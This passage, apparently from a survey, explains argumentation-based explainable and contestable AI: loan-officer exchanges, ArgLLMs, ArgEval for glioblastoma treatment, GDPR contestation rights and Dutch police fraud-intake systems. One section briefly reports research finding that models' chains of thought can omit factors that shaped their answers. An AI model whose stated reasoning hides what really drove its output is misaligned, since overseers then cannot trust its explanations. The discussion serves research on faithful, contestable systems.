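The conflict is resolved as soon as the agents' stances agree. It remains unresolved if they run out of arguments or give up first. Agents cannot withdraw or repeat a contribution.

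The paper's worked example uses only letters. To make it easier to follow, suppose the machine is a bank's loan model, the human is a loan officer, and the explanandum e is "grant the loan". The base scores come from the paper.

| Argument | Role | Machine's base score | Officer's base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| e: Grant the loan | explanandum | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| a: Her income is unstable | attacks e | 0.8 | 0.8 |
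| b: She repaid an earlier loan | supports e | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| c: She changed employers twice last year | supports a | 0.6 | unknown to her |
| d: Her present contract is permanent | attacks a | unknown to it | 0.6 |
| f: The earlier loan was larger than this one | supports b | unknown to it | 0.5 |

Both agents calculate argument strengths with DF-QuAD. For the machine, c raises a from 0.8 to 0.92. The attack on e then exceeds the support by 0.52, so the strength of e is 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.52 = 0.336 and the machine's stance on the loan is negative. For the officer, d lowers a to 0.32 and f raises b to 0.6. The support for e then exceeds the attack by 0.28, so its strength is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.712 and the officer's stance is positive.

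In the first round, the machine contributes a and the officer contributes b. Each already knew the other's argument, so nothing changes. The machine then adds c, the two changes of employer, which the officer didn't know about. If she gives c a base score of 0.2, her strength for a rises to 0.48 and her strength for e falls only to 0.648, so the conflict remains. (The paper prints 0.32 for a, but both the formula and the paper's own figure for e imply 0.48.) If she gives c the maximum base score of 1, a rises to 0.88, e falls to 0.432, and she agrees with the machine.

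She would have changed sides if she had given c a base score above about 0.56. The machine gives c a score of 0.6, so adopting that score would have been enough. Even with the same facts and the same graph, whether the dispute is settled can therefore depend on a number that she chooses privately and never has to justify.

### Why the weaker argument works

Suppose that the officer gave c a base score of 0.2 and it is her turn. She can attack a with d (0.6) or support b with f (0.5), and the machine will give either argument the same base score as she does. The stronger argument is d, but f is the one that works:

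- If she adds d, the machine's strength for a drops from 0.92 to 0.8, because c supports a just as strongly as d attacks it. The strength of e rises from 0.336 to 0.42, and the machine is still against the loan.
- If she adds f, the machine's strength for b rises from 0.4 to 0.7, since nothing opposes it. The strength of e rises to 0.546, and the machine is now for the loan.

She can't do this calculation herself because she doesn't know the machine's base scores. Rago and colleagues define two ways for an agent to choose which argument to offer. A greedy agent offers the strongest argument it has for its side, which here is d. A counterfactual agent tries out each argument on the shared graph, using its own base scores, and offers the one with the largest effect on e. By the officer's base scores, f would raise e by 0.24 and d would raise it by 0.216, so a counterfactual agent would offer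 f.

The margin is small and depends on the base score she gave c, the machine's last argument. If she had dismissed c with a base score of 0, d would have appeared to raise e by 0.288, and she would have chosen d, overlooking that c protects a from her attack.

The greedy choice sets her back less than the example suggests, though. If she offers d, fails, and adds f on her next turn, the machine's strength for e rises to 0.63. A better first choice would save her a turn here, which matters mostly if people lose patience or the system limits how much they can say.

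### What the simulations found

Rago and colleagues tested these behaviours in simulations, with no human participants. The program generated random graphs of 30 arguments and gave two agents different 15-argument parts of each graph. It assigned each agent random base scores and one of four gradual semantics, and repeated this until the two disagreed. It ran 1,000 exchanges per configuration.

The baseline imitates a static explanation. The machine presents all at once its strongest arguments that bear directly on the explanandum, and the simulated human contributes no arguments. This resolved 5.4% of conflicts with one argument and 13.9% with up to four, and allowing a fifth didn't help. The researchers then added confirmation bias by lowering the base score the simulated human gave each new argument. With a reduction of 0.2, the explanation with up to four arguments resolved only 8.6%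 of conflicts.

The table shows results for the counterfactual method with the same reduction, but here the human can reply. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures for how often the human ended up with the machine's original stance.

| Machine | Base score it gives the human's arguments | Conflicts resolved | Human came round | Machine changed its stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
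| One-shot, human silent | none to score | 8.6% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Greedy | 0 | 18.8% | 14.9% | 3.9% |
| Greedy | 0.5 | 42.2% | 13.3% | 28.9% |
| Greedy | 1 | 55.5% | 11.3% | 44.2% |
| Counterfactual | 0.5 | 48.4% | 20.1% | 28.3% |

The increase from 8.6% to 18.8% seems to come mostly from the machine giving more arguments. When the researchers limited the greedy machine to three arguments, it resolved 9.8%, which was not significantly different from the one-shot result. With four it resolved 11.9%. So a dialogue with the same number of arguments is only slightly better than a single list, at least if the machine ignores what the human says.

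(It doesn't ignore her entirely. Even with a base score of 0, the machine changed its stance in 3.9% of conflicts, presumably because a new argument that starts at 0 can still gain strength from its own supporters.)

The large gains come from the machine giving more weight to the human's arguments, and they consist entirely of the machine changing its stance more often. As that weight rises from 0 to 1, the share of conflicts in which the human changes stance falls from 14.9% to 11.3%. Switching from greedy to counterfactual at a weight of 0.5 raises that share from 13.3% to 20.1%, while the machine changes its stance about as often as before.

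The percentages probably don't carry over to real operators. Half of the edges were attacks and half were supports, placed at random, and the arguments had no content for anyone to find convincing or silly. The order of the results is more likely to hold, because it follows from how the strengths are computed, but real operators can get bored, offended or confused, and the simulated human cannot.

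### What the exchanges take for granted

The agents are truthful in that they contribute only attacks and supports from their private graphs, but under all three behaviours they offer arguments only for their own side. In the loan example, the machine's private graph includes the applicant's repayment of an earlier loan as a point in her favour. The machine would never raise this while arguing against the loan, so it comes up only because the officer raises it. A SHAP list would have shown the repaid loan with a positive number from the start. An operator who uses an exchange to investigate an output should therefore also ask for the machine's reasons on the other side, or for its whole private graph.

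If both agents know two arguments, they must also agree on whether one attacks or supports the other. This rules out a dispute over whether "no fatigue" attacks the flu diagnosis or only the headache. It also rules out the loan applicant's objection that parental leave shouldn't count as an interruption of employment, unless she can recast it as a new argument. Rago and colleagues leave the effects of this assumption to future work.

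The operator can do more when she objects to a weight. In the payment QBAF, lowering the seasonal pattern's base score from 0.5 to one third brought the claim back to the threshold. She can't change that score in an exchange, because the base scores of known arguments stay fixed. But she can attack the seasonal pattern with a new argument, that the pattern rests on a single year. If the machine gives this argument a strength of one third, the seasonal pattern's strength falls to exactly one third.

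EQR similarly assumes, when it classifies how disputes can end, that both sides already agree on the state of the world, the language and the logic. Taken literally, this excludes the most ordinary objection, that the system has a fact wrong. But the two sides in the weather example disagree about whether a channel is reliable, which suggests that the assumption isn't meant so strictly.

The operator and the system can most easily share a vocabulary when the arguments are about things like contracts and repayments. If the system's next argument is a cluster of hidden neurons, the operator won't know how to reply.

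Finally, the framework assumes that the human's reasons already form a QBAF, but a working system would only need to record which argument the operator is adding, what it attacks or supports, and whether she now agrees with the output. Her base scores stay private, so she doesn't have to write them down or even have any. It is harder to turn her sentence into an argument with the right edge. If a language model does this, it may attach her objection to the wrong place, so she should see the edge and confirm it before the system recomputes its output.

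### Agreement is not correctness

When the officer's argument f moves the machine's rating of the explanandum to 0.546, the conflict counts as resolved. Both now favor granting the loan, but they still disagree about the applicant. The machine rates "her income is unstable" at 0.92, but her repayment record now nearly balances this in its evaluation. The officer rates the same claim at 0.48 and doubts that her income is unstable at all. Resolution depends only on whether their stances on the explanandum match, so strengths of 0.51 and 0.99 count as agreement, while 0.49 and 0.51 count as conflict.

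More seriously, nothing in the exchange checks whether an argument is true. If the officer misread the file and the earlier loan was smaller than this one, f still moves the machine to 0.546. In the simulations, the machine gives every argument from the human the same base score, whether it is a documented fact or a hunch. Rago and colleagues call this a restrictive starting point and warn about machines that believe people too readily. They prove that if the machine gives a new argument a base score of 1 and no other argument attacks or supports it, any argument it attacks drops to 0 if that argument has no supporters. One sentence from the officer would then cancel a reason that the model had learned from thousands of cases.

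A machine that gives the officer's arguments no weight creates the opposite risk. Most resolved conflicts then end with her accepting its assessment, and the counterfactual method, which picks arguments for their effect on the result, makes the machine better at persuading her. If the model is wrong about this applicant, a well-chosen argument c can lead the officer to refuse a loan that she was right to support.

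The resolution rate doesn't distinguish between these cases, and the simulations couldn't have done so either, because randomly generated graphs have no correct answer. A more informative experiment would use cases with known outcomes, such as loans that borrowers did or didn't repay, and count how often the exchange ended with the correct answer. It would also vary whether the system or the operator was wrong at the start. A good system should change its answer when the operator is right and keep it when she is mistaken, which it can't do if it gives all her arguments a single fixed weight.

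One remedy would be for the bank to give f a low base score until someone has looked up the earlier loan, and a high one afterwards. The machine changes its stance only if it gives f a base score above about 0.39, so the bank would know that the decision depends on this fact and that the fact is worth checking.

The shared graph helps with such checks because it records the arguments that changed each agent's stance. Under DF-QuAD, if an agent becomes more favourable to the explanandum, the graph must contain at least one argument for it, and if the agent becomes less favourable, at least one against it. An unresolved exchange between two greedy agents, or two counterfactual agents that use DF-QuAD, contains arguments on both sides as long as each agent contributed something. A supervisor who receives this record can see what each side relied on, which may be more useful than an agreement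 reached because one side gave in.

### Exchanges about images, and with people

In *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (2025), Kori, Rago and Toni adapt the idea to image classifiers. Two software agents debate an image, each arguing for a different class. The original exchanges required all participants to interpret an argument the same way, but here an agent can interpret the other's argument differently from how it was stated. The paper reports that the debates are more faithful to the classifier than conventional explanation methods. The operator may learn which visual features support each class, but she has no turn in the debate to object that one of them is a shadow.

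Kilic and colleagues studied what experts and non-experts expect of a digital health companion that argues with its users about changing their behaviour. According to Kakas and colleagues' summary of the results, the extent to which the companion challenges or supports a user's attitude can influence both the interaction and the user's acceptance of the companion. If operators turn out to prefer systems that yield to them, they will give those systems higher satisfaction ratings, and a bank that tunes its system to those ratings could end up with one that accepts any objection a loan officer makes confidently.

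## Letting a successful objection change the decision

An argumentative exchange can change the machine's evaluation of a loan from negative to positive, but the bank may still refuse the loan. The exchange changes only the two sides' argument graphs, so someone has to connect those graphs to the decision.

Leofante and colleagues describe five parts that a contestable system needs. The system has a model that produces outputs, a method for explaining them, and a redress method that changes something when an objection succeeds. The person who objects needs a source of grounds, such as a letter from the employer who encouraged the applicant's career breaks. The two sides need a channel, which can be ordinary conversation or a formal message language.

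Most work on explainable AI does not cover redress. A counterfactual explanation identifies what a loan applicant must change to be approved, but Leofante and colleagues object that this ignores the possibility that the refusal was a mistake. If the bank's rules are hand-written, redress can be as simple as adding an exception for parental leave, whereas a trained classifier may need further training. One tool they describe, FIND, shows users what certain neurons in a text classifier respond to, using a word cloud for each. Users can disable a neuron that responds to irrelevant words, and fine-tuning then adjusts the model to work without it.

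### Editing a description of a model

When an operator deletes an edge from a SpArX graph, she gets a graph she agrees with, but the network still makes the old decision. The merged graph only describes the network, and no mechanism applies her edit to the network itself.

An exact graph is more useful for this. In Potyka's translation, every edge is a weight in the network, so the team can make the same edit to the model. In the small loan network, deleting the career break's attack on h1 raises the score of the applicant with a job and a break from 0.658 to 0.751. But the same network scores every applicant, so the score of an applicant with a break and no job also rises, from 0.233 to 0.378. The team would have to decide whether it wanted that second increase too.

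Yin and colleagues study the reverse problem, in which the operator names the strength she wants an argument to have and a program looks for edge weights that produce it. Sometimes no weights can do this. For example, if no weight is negative, an argument with attackers and no supporters can't rise above its base score. The method works whether or not she has grounds for wanting that strength.

If the system decides by evaluating the graph, an edit takes effect as soon as the program recomputes the strengths. AA-CBR works this way, with past cases as the arguments. In more recent systems, a language model writes the arguments.

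### Argumentative language models

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, introduced a method they call ArgLLMs, which judges whether a claim is true or false:

1. The language model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it, or declines if it finds no convincing argument. In a deeper version, it then does the same for each of these two arguments, which makes seven arguments including the claim.
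2. The model rates each argument from 0% to 100%, according to how well it supports or refutes its target and how accurate it is. These ratings are the base scores. The claim gets either a neutral 0.5 or the model's own confidence that it is true.
3. DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength. If it is above 0.5, the verdict is "true".

The language model plays no part in computing the verdict from the graph, so the same graph always gives the same verdict. In one of the paper's examples, the model Mixtral wrongly judged a claim false because it had given a fallacious opposing argument a base score of 0.9. When a user lowered that score to 0.5, the program recomputed the graph and the verdict became "true".

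*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) puts the method into a web application. Users can move a slider to change a base score, add attackers and supporters, or type an objection into a chat for the system to turn into an argument. They can also upload documents for the model to draw on. The application is a prototype that handles one user and one yes-or-no question at a time.

### Accuracy, and where it comes from

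Freedman and colleagues tested seven language models on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires strategic reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical board exams. The comparison methods were asking for a verdict directly, asking for a confidence score, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The table averages the paper's results over the seven models, using the version with one argument on each side.

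| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72% | 66% | 60% |
| Confidence score | 72% | 65% | 59% |
| Chain of thought | 74% | 68% | 62% |
| ArgLLM, claim starts at 0.5 | 67% | 60% | 55% |
| ArgLLM, claim starts at the model's confidence | 74% | 66% | 58% |

The paper concludes that ArgLLMs perform comparably with chain of thought. That is roughly right for the last row, although chain of thought is about four points ahead on MedClaim. Deeper graphs did no better on average when the claim's starting score was the model's confidence in it. The models were mostly small, and all are old by 2026 standards. The one larger model, GPT-4o, scored 85% on MedClaim with either a direct question or chain of thought, and 83% with the best ArgLLM version.

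The second and last rows differ by no more than about one percentage point on every dataset, so the arguments add almost nothing to the accuracy achieved by the model's confidence in the claim alone. If the claim starts at 0.5 and the graph has one argument on each side, the result depends only on which argument has the higher score, and accuracy is four to six points lower than with the confidence score alone.

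In the paper's opening example, the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain has a supporter scored 0.85, an attacker scored 0.70, and a final score of 0.75. Under DF-QuAD, these scores imply a starting score of about 0.71. The model had already rated the claim as probably true, and the two arguments together raised its score by only 0.04. An operator who disputes the supporter is therefore disputing a small part of the verdict, and no argument in the graph explains the 0.71.

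### What the proofs guarantee about an edit

Freedman and colleagues prove that edits change the claim's strength only in the expected direction. They call an argument "pro" if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if the number is odd. Under DF-QuAD, adding a pro argument or raising its base score never lowers the claim's strength, and doing the same with a con argument never raises it. ArgLLM graphs are trees, in which every argument has a single path to the claim, so no argument can both help and hurt the claim, as "new payee" did in the payment example.

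An edit may still have no effect, for example if it adds a supporter to an argument that already has one of strength 1. The quadratic energy semantics guarantees a strict change, but it was slightly less accurate in the experiments. Neither semantics guarantees that an edit's effect is large enough to change the verdict.

### A contraindication in numbers

*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A system recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a condition that the drug treats. A physician adds that the patient has a contraindication, and the program recomputes the graph. The paper gives no numbers, so suppose that the drug is ibuprofen, the system recommends any drug with a strength above 0.5, and the scores are as follows.

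| Argument | Role | Base score |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribe ibuprofen | recommendation | 0.5 |
| The knee pain fits osteoarthritis | supports the recommendation | 0.5 |
| Ibuprofen relieves osteoarthritis pain | supports the recommendation | 0.6 |
| The patient has severe kidney disease | added by the physician | 0.9 |

Before the edit, the combined support is 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.8, and the recommendation's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9.

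In the example by Vasileiou and colleagues, the contraindication attacks the argument that the drug works. This lowers the strength of "ibuprofen relieves osteoarthritis pain" from 0.6 to 0.06 and the combined support for the recommendation to 0.53, but the recommendation still has a strength of 0.765. Even a contraindication with a base score of 1 would only lower it to 0.75, because under DF-QuAD the diagnosis supports the drug whether or not it works.

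If the contraindication attacks the recommendation directly, the attack (0.9) exceeds the support (0.8) by 0.1. The recommendation's strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, and the system no longer recommends ibuprofen. A direct attack is also more accurate medically, since kidney disease makes ibuprofen dangerous to take but doesn't stop it from relieving pain. If she types her objection into a chat, she should therefore confirm which argument it attacks.

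One more supporting argument can still reverse this result. If someone adds that ibuprofen helped this patient last year, with a score of 0.6, the combined support rises to 0.92, the strength rises to 0.51, and the system recommends ibuprofen again. A physician would expect severe kidney disease to rule the drug out however well it had worked, but DF-QuAD only weighs the disease against the other reasons. A hospital would need a separate rule for contraindications that nothing should outweigh.

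### Invented arguments, ArgRAG and MArgE

The physician can check the patient's kidney results, but the language model may have made up its own arguments. In an ArgLLM, the same model generates the arguments and scores them, so the scores offer little protection against an argument that cites an invented study.

ArgRAG takes its evidence from retrieved documents, so the operator can compare an argument with its source. *Neurosymbolic Retrievers for Retrieval-augmented Generation* (2026) describes ArgRAG as a system that models how the evidence supports or attacks a claim, computes the arguments' strengths, and needs no training. The same paper criticises ArgRAG for leaving retrieval opaque. The operator can see how the documents combined but not why the system chose them, so she may not notice that an important one is missing.

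*MArgE* (2025) combines arguments from three open models, so one model's arguments can counter another's mistakes. GPT-4o mini supplies the base scores. MArgE was more accurate than GPT-4o mini's own chain of thought on two datasets, by 3.5% and 1.0%, but less accurate on the third, MedClaim. The paper suggests that the open models lacked the medical knowledge to write good arguments.

Vasileiou and colleagues propose linking every argument to the passage it came from. This would expose arguments with no source, but someone would still have to read each passage to check whether it supports the argument.

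### An objection that holds for later patients

The edits so far are local, meaning they change the graph for only one case. An ArgLLM writes new arguments for the next patient and may repeat the mistake. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) present ArgEval, a system that keeps the correction. They call a method globally contestable if an objection to one case can change the method's interpretable part in a way that improves performance on other cases of the same kind.

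ArgEval does most of its work before it sees a patient:

1. A language model reads policy documents, such as clinical guidelines, and lists the possible decisions.
2. For each decision, it builds a general QBAF from the documents. Every argument except the recommendation itself has a condition that says when it applies, such as a low score for the patient's ability to carry out daily activities.
3. When a case arrives, the model extracts the facts that the conditions refer to, such as age and tumour location.
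4. A program removes every argument whose condition isn't met, along with any arguments that attack or support it, and computes the strengths with DF-QuAD.

In the ibuprofen example, the physician would add the attack from kidney disease to the general graph and restrict it to patients with severe kidney disease. If she forgot this condition, the recommendation would fall to 0.45 for everyone with osteoarthritis, and the system would stop recommending ibuprofen to patients who could safely take it. She would not notice the mistake from the current case, because its result would look correct with or without the condition.

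Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on treatment for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They used four clinical guidelines, nine treatments and 360 invented patients, and took the correct labels from rules that an oncologist had reviewed. The best version matched 88.2% of the labels, compared with 86.3% for the same language model without argumentation. ArgEval also used fewer than half as many output tokens as any method without argumentation. But accuracy ranged from 44% to 88% across the sixteen versions, probably because a flaw in a general graph affects every patient.

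They then chose a version that matched 80.1% of the labels and corrected it using the case of a single elderly patient. The system had wrongly ranked surgery and a full course of radiotherapy above a suitable drug. For radiotherapy, the researchers adjusted the base scores of the arguments until the treatment's strength was just below 0.5. For surgery, the graph already contained the right contraindications, but the language model had not inferred that they applied to a tumour in the thalamus. The researchers therefore clarified the descriptions of two facts the model had to extract. The share of labels matched rose to 87.8%, a net gain of about 250 out of 3,240.

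The corrected version beat every other method that used the same language model, but its lead over the plain model was only about three labels. The correction also benefited from the use of invented patients, whose records combined a few fixed values. A third of them had a tumour in the thalamus, so clarifying what that meant for surgery could correct up to 120 labels at once. Real patients vary more, so one objection would probably repair a smaller share of cases.

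The measure of success is also easy to satisfy. A treatment labelled "recommended" counts as matched if its score is between 0.5 and 1, "maybe recommended" between 0.25 and 0.75, and "not recommended" between 0 and 0.5. If these ranges include their endpoints, a system that gave every treatment exactly 0.5 would match every label. A separate measure of how well ArgEval ranked the treatments also improved, from 0.965 to 0.978, so the correction did more than move scores into the right ranges.

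The net gain doesn't show how many correct labels the correction made wrong. Fixing 300 labels and making 50 wrong gives the same net gain as fixing 250 and making none wrong, and both would count as global contestability. Before accepting such a correction, a hospital should rerun its past cases and have a clinician review every recommendation that changed.

### Why the model wrote those arguments

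Freedman and colleagues call their graphs faithful explanations, and anyone can repeat the arithmetic that leads from the arguments and scores to the verdict. But a language model produced those arguments and scores, and the graph doesn't show why. Suppose the model gives "the knee pain fits osteoarthritis" 0.7 for a man and 0.5 for a woman with identical notes. Each graph would correctly explain its own verdict without mentioning the patient's sex.

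Researchers have found a similar problem with chains of thought. In the 2025 paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen and colleagues found that chains of thought can leave out factors that affected the answer. Barez and colleagues concluded the same year that a chain of thought isn't enough to explain a model faithfully. In 2026, Dejl and colleagues cited both papers as a reason to use argumentation instead.

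An argument graph solves part of the problem because an ArgLLM's verdict has to follow from its graph, whereas a model can give an answer that doesn't follow from its chain of thought. If the operator removes a bad argument, she also removes its effect on the verdict. But the findings about chains of thought give no reason to expect the same models to reveal everything that influenced them when they write arguments or assign scores. The experiments with ArgLLMs and ArgEval measure accuracy, so they can't show whether the models do.

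How much remains unexplained depends on the design. The most accurate ArgLLMs rely heavily on the model's initial confidence in the claim. In ArgEval, every version that started the recommendation at 0.5 matched more labels than its counterpart using the model's own estimate. The lenient measure may have helped those versions, but they also ranked the treatments better in six of eight comparisons. ArgEval also fixes its base scores before it processes any patient's notes, so a patient's sex can't influence them. The patient's sex can still affect which facts the language model extracts from the notes, but the operator can check those facts against the notes.

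The operator's team can test for hidden influences by changing one irrelevant detail, regenerating the graph several times and comparing the scores. The glioblastoma data would suit this test because its 360 patients form 180 pairs that differ only in sex, which is normally irrelevant to the choice of treatment.

### Wrong objections and unclear authority

The proofs about edits hold for false objections too. If the physician has opened another patient's kidney results, the recommendation still falls from 0.9 to 0.45. Nothing checks whether the objection is true, as with the simulated machine that gave every human argument full weight. Leofante and colleagues ask for grounds, but a slider like the one in ArgLLM-App lets a user change a score without giving any. A system used for real decisions should at least require a reason and a source, and keep the old value so someone can undo the change.

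It also matters who may make which changes. Vasileiou and colleagues list the lack of clear roles as an open problem, including how to resolve disagreements. A physician's mistaken local edit affects one patient, for whom she is already responsible, but a mistaken global edit also affects her colleagues' patients, and the colleagues may not know that anything has changed. Two physicians could also keep reversing each other's edits to the same base score.

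One reasonable approach would let the physician change the graph for her own patient immediately, but treat her change to the general graph as a proposal. The people responsible for the clinical guidelines would then review the proposal and its effects on past cases. This would delay some good corrections to the general graph, but the physician's own patient would not have to wait.

### The legal right to contest a decision

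In the European Union, people have a legal right to object to automated decisions that affect them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) explains that such decisions are allowed only under certain conditions, such as the person's consent. Even then, Article 22(3) gives that person "at least the right" to human intervention and to contest the decision. Other articles entitle them to meaningful information about the logic involved.

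This right belongs to the loan applicant or the patient, and the operator may be the human who has to respond to the objection. Prajescu and Confalonieri argue that computational argumentation is well suited to these requirements, but the regulation doesn't prescribe any technique. A bank employee could overturn a refusal by hand without changing the model, which could then refuse the next applicant for the same bad reason.

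In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authorities' risk model was about twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality as possible fraudsters, according to Prajescu and Confalonieri. Correcting one family's file would have left the model just as biased against the others.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, argues that the European Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR would weaken Article 22, because a company could justify an automated decision by designing its service to depend on one. She works for European Digital Rights, which campaigns on such issues, so this is a critic's reading. The Council of the EU agreed its own position on 21 October 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *Digital Rulebook*, 2026), but negotiations with the European Parliament can begin only once the Parliament has agreed one (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules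 promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). The present Article 22 remains in force until the Council and Parliament agree on a text.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds an explicit right to a clear and meaningful explanation of significant decisions made with high-risk AI systems. Prajescu and Confalonieri expected it to be among the last provisions to take effect, but their timetable predates the changes to the EU's AI rules adopted on 29 June 2026 (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*). An explanation under Article 86 could give an applicant grounds for an objection, but the right to contest the decision comes from the GDPR.

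## Which question to ask next, and when to stop

People who review a contested decision rarely have all the facts. A physician about to prescribe ibuprofen could read the patient's latest blood test, check that the laboratory put the right name on it, or phone the previous doctor. Each check takes time, and some can't change the decision whatever they reveal. Researchers in computational argumentation have worked out how to tell which checks could still change the decision and when no remaining check could.

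### Stability and relevance

An incomplete argumentation framework divides its arguments into certain and uncertain ones, and its attacks likewise. A completion settles every uncertain item as present or absent, so each completion is an ordinary argumentation framework. Suppose the physician has three arguments:

- T: Prescribe ibuprofen, because it relieves the pain.
- U: The latest blood test shows severe kidney disease.
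- V: The latest blood test belongs to another patient.

U attacks T, and V attacks U. The physician hasn't looked at the test yet, so U and V are uncertain and there are four completions:

| U holds | V holds | Status of T |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | accepted |
| no | yes | accepted |
| yes | no | rejected |
| yes | yes | accepted |

An argument is stable if it has the same status in every completion. T is not stable yet, because its status in the third row differs from the others. If the physician learns that V holds, only the second and fourth rows remain, so T becomes stable and U no longer matters. If she learns that U does not hold, T also becomes stable and V no longer matters. If she learns that U holds, T's status still depends on V, and if she learns that V does not hold, it still depends on U.

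*Stability in Abstract Argumentation* (Mailly and Rossit, 2020) proposed that a negotiating program could use stability to recognise when to stop bargaining and accept an offer. *Arguing with incomplete information* (Odekerken, 2024) added relevance, which identifies the findings worth looking for. A finding is relevant to a status if it belongs to a set of findings that makes the status stable but would not if any were removed. For accepting T, there are two such sets, each with a single finding, "V holds" and "U does not hold". The only such set for rejecting T contains both "U holds" and "V does not hold".

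Relevance doesn't determine which check should come first. If the physician starts with U, she needs a second check only if the test shows severe kidney disease. If she starts with V, she needs one unless the test is another patient's. Suppose 5% of such tests show severe kidney disease and 1% carry the wrong name. Starting with U then takes 1.05 checks on average, compared with 1.99 for V. In practice she would also consider how long each check takes.

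A dialogue under the EQR protocol can continue after T has become stable, because its stopping rule doesn't test for stability.

### Fraud complaints at the Netherlands Police

Odekerken developed these ideas with Floris Bex and other colleagues for the Netherlands Police, which receives tens of thousands of complaints about online trade fraud every year. A typical complainant has paid a web shop or second-hand seller and received nothing. The old web form left out so much information that analysts often had to contact people to get it.

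The police system uses ASPIC+, a formalism that builds arguments from facts and rules, including rules that usually hold but have exceptions. The uncertainty is now in the facts, and one new fact can create several arguments or defeat several others. An incomplete framework may count a completion that contains both an argument based on the complainant having paid and one based on her not having paid. The ASPIC+ version rules this out because it excludes contradictory facts.

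Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information*, give a small example about a web shop:

- If the shop's web address resembles that of a popular shop, it is a deliberate misspelling.
- If the address is a deliberate misspelling, the shop is deceptive.
- If its prices are unrealistically low, the shop is deceptive.
- If a trustmark company has registered it, the shop is not deceptive.

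If the police know only that the address resembles a popular shop's, they can conclude for now that the shop is deceptive. This conclusion isn't stable, since a trustmark registration would create an equally strong argument against it. Even if the shop is unregistered, someone could still establish that the resemblance is innocent. The conclusion becomes stable if the shop is unregistered and either the misspelling is confirmed or the prices are unrealistically low, so all three findings are relevant.

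The intake system combines current conclusions, stability and relevance in a loop:

1. The complainant describes what happened. The program extracts facts by matching text patterns, and the complainant corrects any mistakes.
2. The program works out which conclusions the known facts justify.
3. It checks whether these conclusions are stable. If they are, it gives its advice with an explanation.
4. Otherwise it finds the relevant questions, asks the one with the highest priority, and returns to step 2.

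For example, if a woman has waited three months for a parcel, the program may need to ask whether she paid for it. If she didn't, it stops asking questions, because under a simplified version of the rules she can't be a victim of fraud.

The real system has 43 rules and 15 facts that it can ask about. Each fact can be true, false or still unknown, which gives 14,348,907 combinations. Ruling out contradictory combinations, such as a fake proof of delivery for someone who never ordered anything, leaves 5,443,200.

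The program only advises. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*, complainants can file a report whatever the advice, and the police process every report. The program has been online since September 2019, and the register still listed it as in use in November 2025. Odekerken reports more than 300,000 uses and an average user rating of 4.3 out of 5.

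Police analysts typically decide independently of the advice, and they agree with it in about 85% of submitted complaints. This rate does not measure how often the advice or the analysts are right. It also excludes people who followed advice not to file, because no analyst assessed their cases.

The police had also tried machine learning to predict the advice directly from the complaint. This approach didn't account for the missing information, and its advice was hard to explain. It also lacked good training data, because analysts had often been too busy to ask all the relevant questions.

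### Suspect web shops

A second system helps analysts decide whether a web shop is fraudulent or merely has delivery problems. No legal rules define a fraudulent web shop, so analysts rely on experience. The system imitates this by comparing the shop with earlier ones. If an analyst judged an earlier shop fraudulent when it had no terms and conditions, offered safe payment and had some complaints, then a shop with no terms and conditions, no safe payment and many complaints must be fraudulent too.

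A program first collects the shop's pages and extracts features from them. Rules then turn the features into factors, such as a fake trustmark logo, that count for or against the shop. The program compares these factors with the precedents. If no precedent settles the matter, the result is "undecided".

Some factors remain uncertain until a person investigates them. In one example, a shop seems honest because its Chamber of Commerce and VAT numbers are valid. The system also shows the analyst that its advice would change if payments went to a foreign bank account, and that she can check this by making a payment. She can also correct a feature that the program got wrong.

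Because the police take fraudulent shops offline, an analyst has to check every piece of advice. The system shows her what could change the result so that she doesn't simply approve it. Odekerken describes the system as implemented at the police, but gives no figures for how often it agrees with analysts. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* lists two more police applications from Odekerken's research, a search system for types of crime and a flexible to-do list for officers.

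### How hard it is to compute the answer

Twenty uncertain arguments give more than a million completions. One completion with a different result shows that an argument isn't stable, but proving stability means ruling out all such completions. For the cautious grounded semantics used by the police, deciding stability is coNP-complete in both incomplete frameworks and ASPIC+, so exact methods can be very slow in the worst case.

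Relevance is NP-complete in incomplete frameworks but harder in ASPIC+, where it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. In ASPIC+, one has to search for a set of answers that settles the matter and, for each candidate set, search for later answers that could unsettle it. *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments* (2025) extends relevance to questions about whole sets of arguments, but leaves its exact complexity under grounded semantics open.

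The intake system uses an approximate stability test that runs in polynomial time. It took 1.7 milliseconds on average in a test on 160,000 sets of facts. Every conclusion it labels stable is stable, so it never ends the questioning too early. It can fail to recognise a stable conclusion, in which case the system may ask an unnecessary question.

Odekerken and colleagues later compared this approximate test with an exact one based on answer set programming, in which a general-purpose solver searches for solutions to a set of logical rules. On 351 cases generated from the police rules, both tests took about a tenth of a second, and the approximate test mislabelled 69 of 1,689 conclusions. On the largest synthetic problems, with 5,000 statements, the exact test averaged one second and the approximate test averaged 82 seconds. So there is little reason to approximate stability for rules like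 these, where no rule takes priority over another.

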